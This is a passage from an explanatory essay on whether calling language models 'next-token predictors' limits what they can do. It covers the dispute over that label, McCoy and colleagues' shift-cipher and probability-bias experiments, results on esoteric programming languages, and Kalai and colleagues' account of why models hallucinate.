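Tools can supply information or calculations that a model lacks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects OpenAI's Codex to genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The databases supplied much of the missing information, but Codex still had to write the right queries, and it had learned to write code by next-token prediction.

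Tools can't explain all the later successes. The models that matched classical planners had no tools, and the set-up for the tests with 20-digit products listed none either.

### The dispute over the label

In 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and described them as guessing which word is likely to come next. Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument in 2026, in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, that this description covers only the first stage of training. Piper gave the base version of GPT-2 the words "who was the president in 1880", and the model continued the sentence with invented history instead of answering. Chatbots answer because developers then train them to follow instructions and to prefer accurate, helpful responses. They can also write deliberately improbable text when asked.

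Piper is right that the later training made chatbots answer questions. But GPT-2 is also small and dates from 2019, so comparing it with a current chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Piper's conclusion that almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages is hard to reconcile with what base models can do given many tries. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make the point more carefully in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They write that it is now often factually wrong to say that language models only learn to predict the next token, but that most of the data and computation still go into next-token prediction.

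One reader replied to Piper that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, because further training only shifts its predictions. Alexander reports similar replies and argues that the training objective doesn't describe how either a brain or a model thinks.

The two sides use "next-token predictor" in different senses. Every autoregressive model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so in that sense a model is still a next-token predictor after later training. After reinforcement learning, though, those probabilities determine what the model will do instead of forecasting text that someone else wrote, and the training has adjusted them to earn a high score.

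Critics can use either sense of "next-token predictor", but not both at once. If the term includes reasoning models, those models' successes count against claims about what next-token predictors can't do. If it excludes them, the claims may still hold, but they no longer apply to the chatbots people use.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that "it is predicting the next token" rules out "it is reasoning" only if the two explanations compete, which they usually don't. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic problem. The philosophers make an exception for claims about feelings, because a model that has read many descriptions of feelings could produce more of them without having feelings. The argument doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it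 also applies to base models.

The earlier paper that compared chatbots to Play-Doh also discusses WD-40. Grzankowski and colleagues say that WD-40 is still just a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker didn't redesign it for that use. By the same reasoning, a base model that solves a maths problem is still just a next-token predictor, so the label doesn't settle what the model can do.

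### Which claims can use this defence

Whether a critic can set aside reasoning models depends on what the original claim covered.

Some claims, such as Bender and Koller's, concern only models trained to predict text, so a reasoning model, which has had further training, can't refute them. The same defence partly applies to the "stochastic parrots" paper, which said that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's mind "because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Training on people's ratings of responses might change that. But the defence doesn't apply where a base model has already succeeded, and GPT-3 could add, while some base models keep track of what a character in a story believes.

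Other claims cover all autoregressive models, which generate tokens one after another, regardless of how they were trained. They include LeCun's arguments about compounding errors and fixed computation per token, and the claim by Dziri and colleagues about multiplying with written steps. Reasoning models are fair counterexamples to these claims because they still generate tokens in order after reinforcement learning. Kambhampati's original claim was also about autoregressive models, although he has since treated reasoning models as a partial exception.

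Harper's claim, made in June 2025, was about language models in general. The leading chatbots had already been through reinforcement learning by then, so he can't exclude them now. His claim is still hard to test because he didn't say what would count as understanding.

The defence of claims about pure language models is strongest where only models with further training have succeeded, as with disguised planning problems and 20-digit products. Even there, the lack of a successful base model is weak evidence of a limit unless someone has let one try many times. This would be easy to test for planning, because a program can check every plan. Researchers could give the base version of a successful planner a few hundred tries at each disguised problem and count the problems it solves at least once.

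## Errors that the training objective still predicts

In *Embers of autoregression*, first published in 2023, McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked what a next-token predictor would do badly. Most of the critics so far asked what it could never do, but McCoy and colleagues stressed that their predictions took the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", not "LLMs can't do X".

The paper compares these weaknesses to human back pain, which is common partly because the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a model first trained to predict web text may show traces of that training when used for other tasks.

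### Why probability can matter when there is one right answer

Tasks such as decoding a cipher have only one right answer, regardless of how often people write it. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would still be more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

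The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how likely that text is in general. Only one message fits a coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, and the second shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exact, so it gives wrong candidates some probability too, and the second factor can then determine which candidate it chooses.

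GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when decoding a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", writing "changed" instead of "chanted". If the coded letters favour "chanted" by 20 to 1, but "changed" is 1,000 times as likely in such a sentence, the model will prefer "changed" by 50 to 1. If it could read the code well enough to favour "chanted" by a million to one, it would prefer "chanted" by 1,000 to 1. The bias should therefore shrink as a model gets better at the task. The same bias may also be why models gave the usual answers to altered theory-of-mind stories.

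McCoy and colleagues also predicted that accuracy would be lower on tasks that are rare in the training text, because the model has had less training in which answers fit. They expected unusual inputs to lower accuracy less often, because networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

### The shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "efmk". The same method decodes both, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in web text, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3.

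GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Its wrong answers were often famous quotations. It decoded one message with a shift of 10 as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, as if it had produced likely text regardless of the code.

McCoy and colleagues also kept the shift at 13 and varied how likely the message was. One likely sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some of the words and shuffled the result to make an unlikely one, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones.

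They tested five models on 11 tasks, asking for the answer without prompting for written steps. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
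| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

Some comparisons did not match the predictions. Claude 3 was not significantly better at forming likely acronyms than unlikely ones, and Llama 3 applied an arbitrary formula about as well as the one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. As McCoy and colleagues had expected, the probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving a public figure's birthday, which a model can't work out and which has to be in its training data.

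### Other explanations for the same errors

Another possible explanation for the errors is that GPT-4 had to answer almost immediately, which left it too little computation. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, therefore had models decode seven-letter words in writing, one letter at a time. GPT-4's accuracy, which had been near zero for most shifts, rose to an average of 32%. Three things independently affected its accuracy: how likely the answer was, how common the shift was, and how many places each letter had to move. A lack of computation can explain the effect of distance, but not the other two effects. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely, although both required the same steps.

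A shift of 13 also requires the most steps, because every other shift takes fewer steps in one direction or the other. GPT-4's accuracy still rose sharply at 13. This isn't conclusive evidence that frequency matters, because GPT-4 sometimes moved letters the wrong way, and a shift of 13 leads to the same letter in both directions. The earlier experiment is a better comparison, because direction matters for shifts of both 2 and 3. GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 2, which is simpler but rarer.

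GPT-4's written steps are more evidence of a bias towards likely text. A model might decode the letters S, T, A and Z and then answer "STAY". The bias helps when the working is wrong and the true answer is a common word. On the 100 most likely words with a shift of 13, GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers, 55 of them after working that contained a mistake. In 100 attempts on the least likely words with a shift of 4, it reached only one correct answer this way.

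Tokenization could also cause errors, because a model doesn't receive words as separate letters. But McCoy and colleagues tested all five models and found that they could reliably spell their tokens. Prabhakar and colleagues used only words that are two tokens long for GPT-4, so differences in token count can't explain their results. When they replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect, so it could do the underlying calculation.

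McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that learns statistically would probably do worse on rare tasks, and that any model of text would probably favour likely sentences. These errors may therefore come from fitting the statistics of text in general rather than from predicting one token at a time. Researchers could test this by training similar models on the same text with different objectives. The failure on path-star graphs is easier to attribute to the training procedure, in that case teacher forcing.

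### How much survives training for reasoning

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 but still biased towards likely answers, decoding 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely.

The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared. o1-preview scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, which people rarely do. But these tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On shift ciphers with less likely messages, it also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Even where its accuracy was the same, it sometimes used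 many more tokens on the rare version of a task.

Later models do almost as well on rare shifts as on common ones, at least for likely words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on 25 likely words for each of the 25 possible shifts. Asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right, GPT-4o 80%, and the reasoning model o3-mini 98% at its highest setting. Even if all of o3-mini's mistakes were on the 22 less common shifts, its accuracy on those shifts was still 98%. But the test didn't include unlikely words, which had caused o1-preview the most trouble.

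One result does not fit the simple prediction that models decode more common ciphers more accurately. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) had models infer a cipher from three examples and then decode a longer message. One version of GPT-4o decoded 38% of messages with a shift of 13 but only 3% in Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet. o1 decoded 60% with a shift of 13 and 79% in Atbash, even though Atbash is probably rarer on the web.

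Familiar wording still helped models in 2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight leading models on probability problems. As McCoy and colleagues would predict, performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems by rewording them. The models also averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, but that gap is weak evidence of an effect of frequency in the training data, since counterintuitive problems are hard for people too.

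### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Sharma and Chopra gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in five obscure languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, compared with 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, two of the five obscure languages.

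Rarity can't explain the whole gap, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands. The scores also don't follow the order of rarity. The best result was 11.2% in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, compared with 6.2% in the much more common Brainfuck.

The models did much better when they could run and correct their programs. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Brainfuck, they often got around much of the difficulty by writing a Python program to generate the code, which let them do most of the work in a language they knew well. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems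 instead of 79, and Claude solved 27 instead of 64.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

The training objective also predicts plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. The main example is again birthdays, the one task where the input mattered a great deal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

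Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. To turn a language model into a judge, count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They proved that

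share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If false statements far outnumber valid ones, a well-calibrated model produces falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

The proof considers both kinds of misjudgement. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and so will sometimes write it. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and a calibrated model has to give the missing probability to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are false. The factor of two appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the test.

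Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate on the test is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula then predicts that at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's answers will be false. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

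For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, the number that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so errors in real text should add to the model's own. It also requires δ to be small. Training on text encourages this, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss. Like the bias towards likely answers, these errors come from fitting a distribution of text, and the proof doesn't assume next-token prediction or a transformer.

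The result also depends on what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement in the distribution of documents. A correct new theorem would then count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this by allowing any set of statements to count as errors.

### Why a model can avoid these errors by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, contrary to a common view. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood. It would also predict text poorly, so δ would be large and the inequality would not require any errors. Further training can likewise move a chatbot away from the probabilities it learned from text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice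 questions before reinforcement learning, but less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because of how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

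They propose that each question should state how confident the model needs to be before it answers. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. A model that is right with probability p would expect p − 9(1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. At 80% confidence, it would expect to lose a point by answering.

Such tests certainly reward guessing, but it is less certain that this is the main reason chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues support that explanation with a proof about the best strategy and a review of scoring rules, not with an experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and measured the result.

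Some false answers have a different cause. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. The reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The lack of written steps explains V3's error better than a missing fact does. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' set of questions that people find easy, most wrong answers involved visual perception, which the frequency of text doesn't obviously explain either.

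### How these predictions could fail

The predictions about frequency are easy to check, unlike Bender and Koller's prediction about a "sufficiently sensitive" test, because it is clear in advance which of two scores should be higher. They would be wrong if models did equally well on common and rare versions of a task hard enough to leave room for mistakes. The prediction about birthdays also includes a number. If a well-calibrated base model's error rate were far below the share of facts that appear only once, the assumptions behind the proof would not describe real models.

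The frequency predictions are weaker in that they don't specify the size of the gap. GPT-4's accuracy on the cipher fell from at least 50% with common shifts to less than 3% with rare ones, which matters to anyone using it. o1-preview's gap on acronyms is also in the predicted direction, but at a tenth of a percentage point it would rarely affect anyone.
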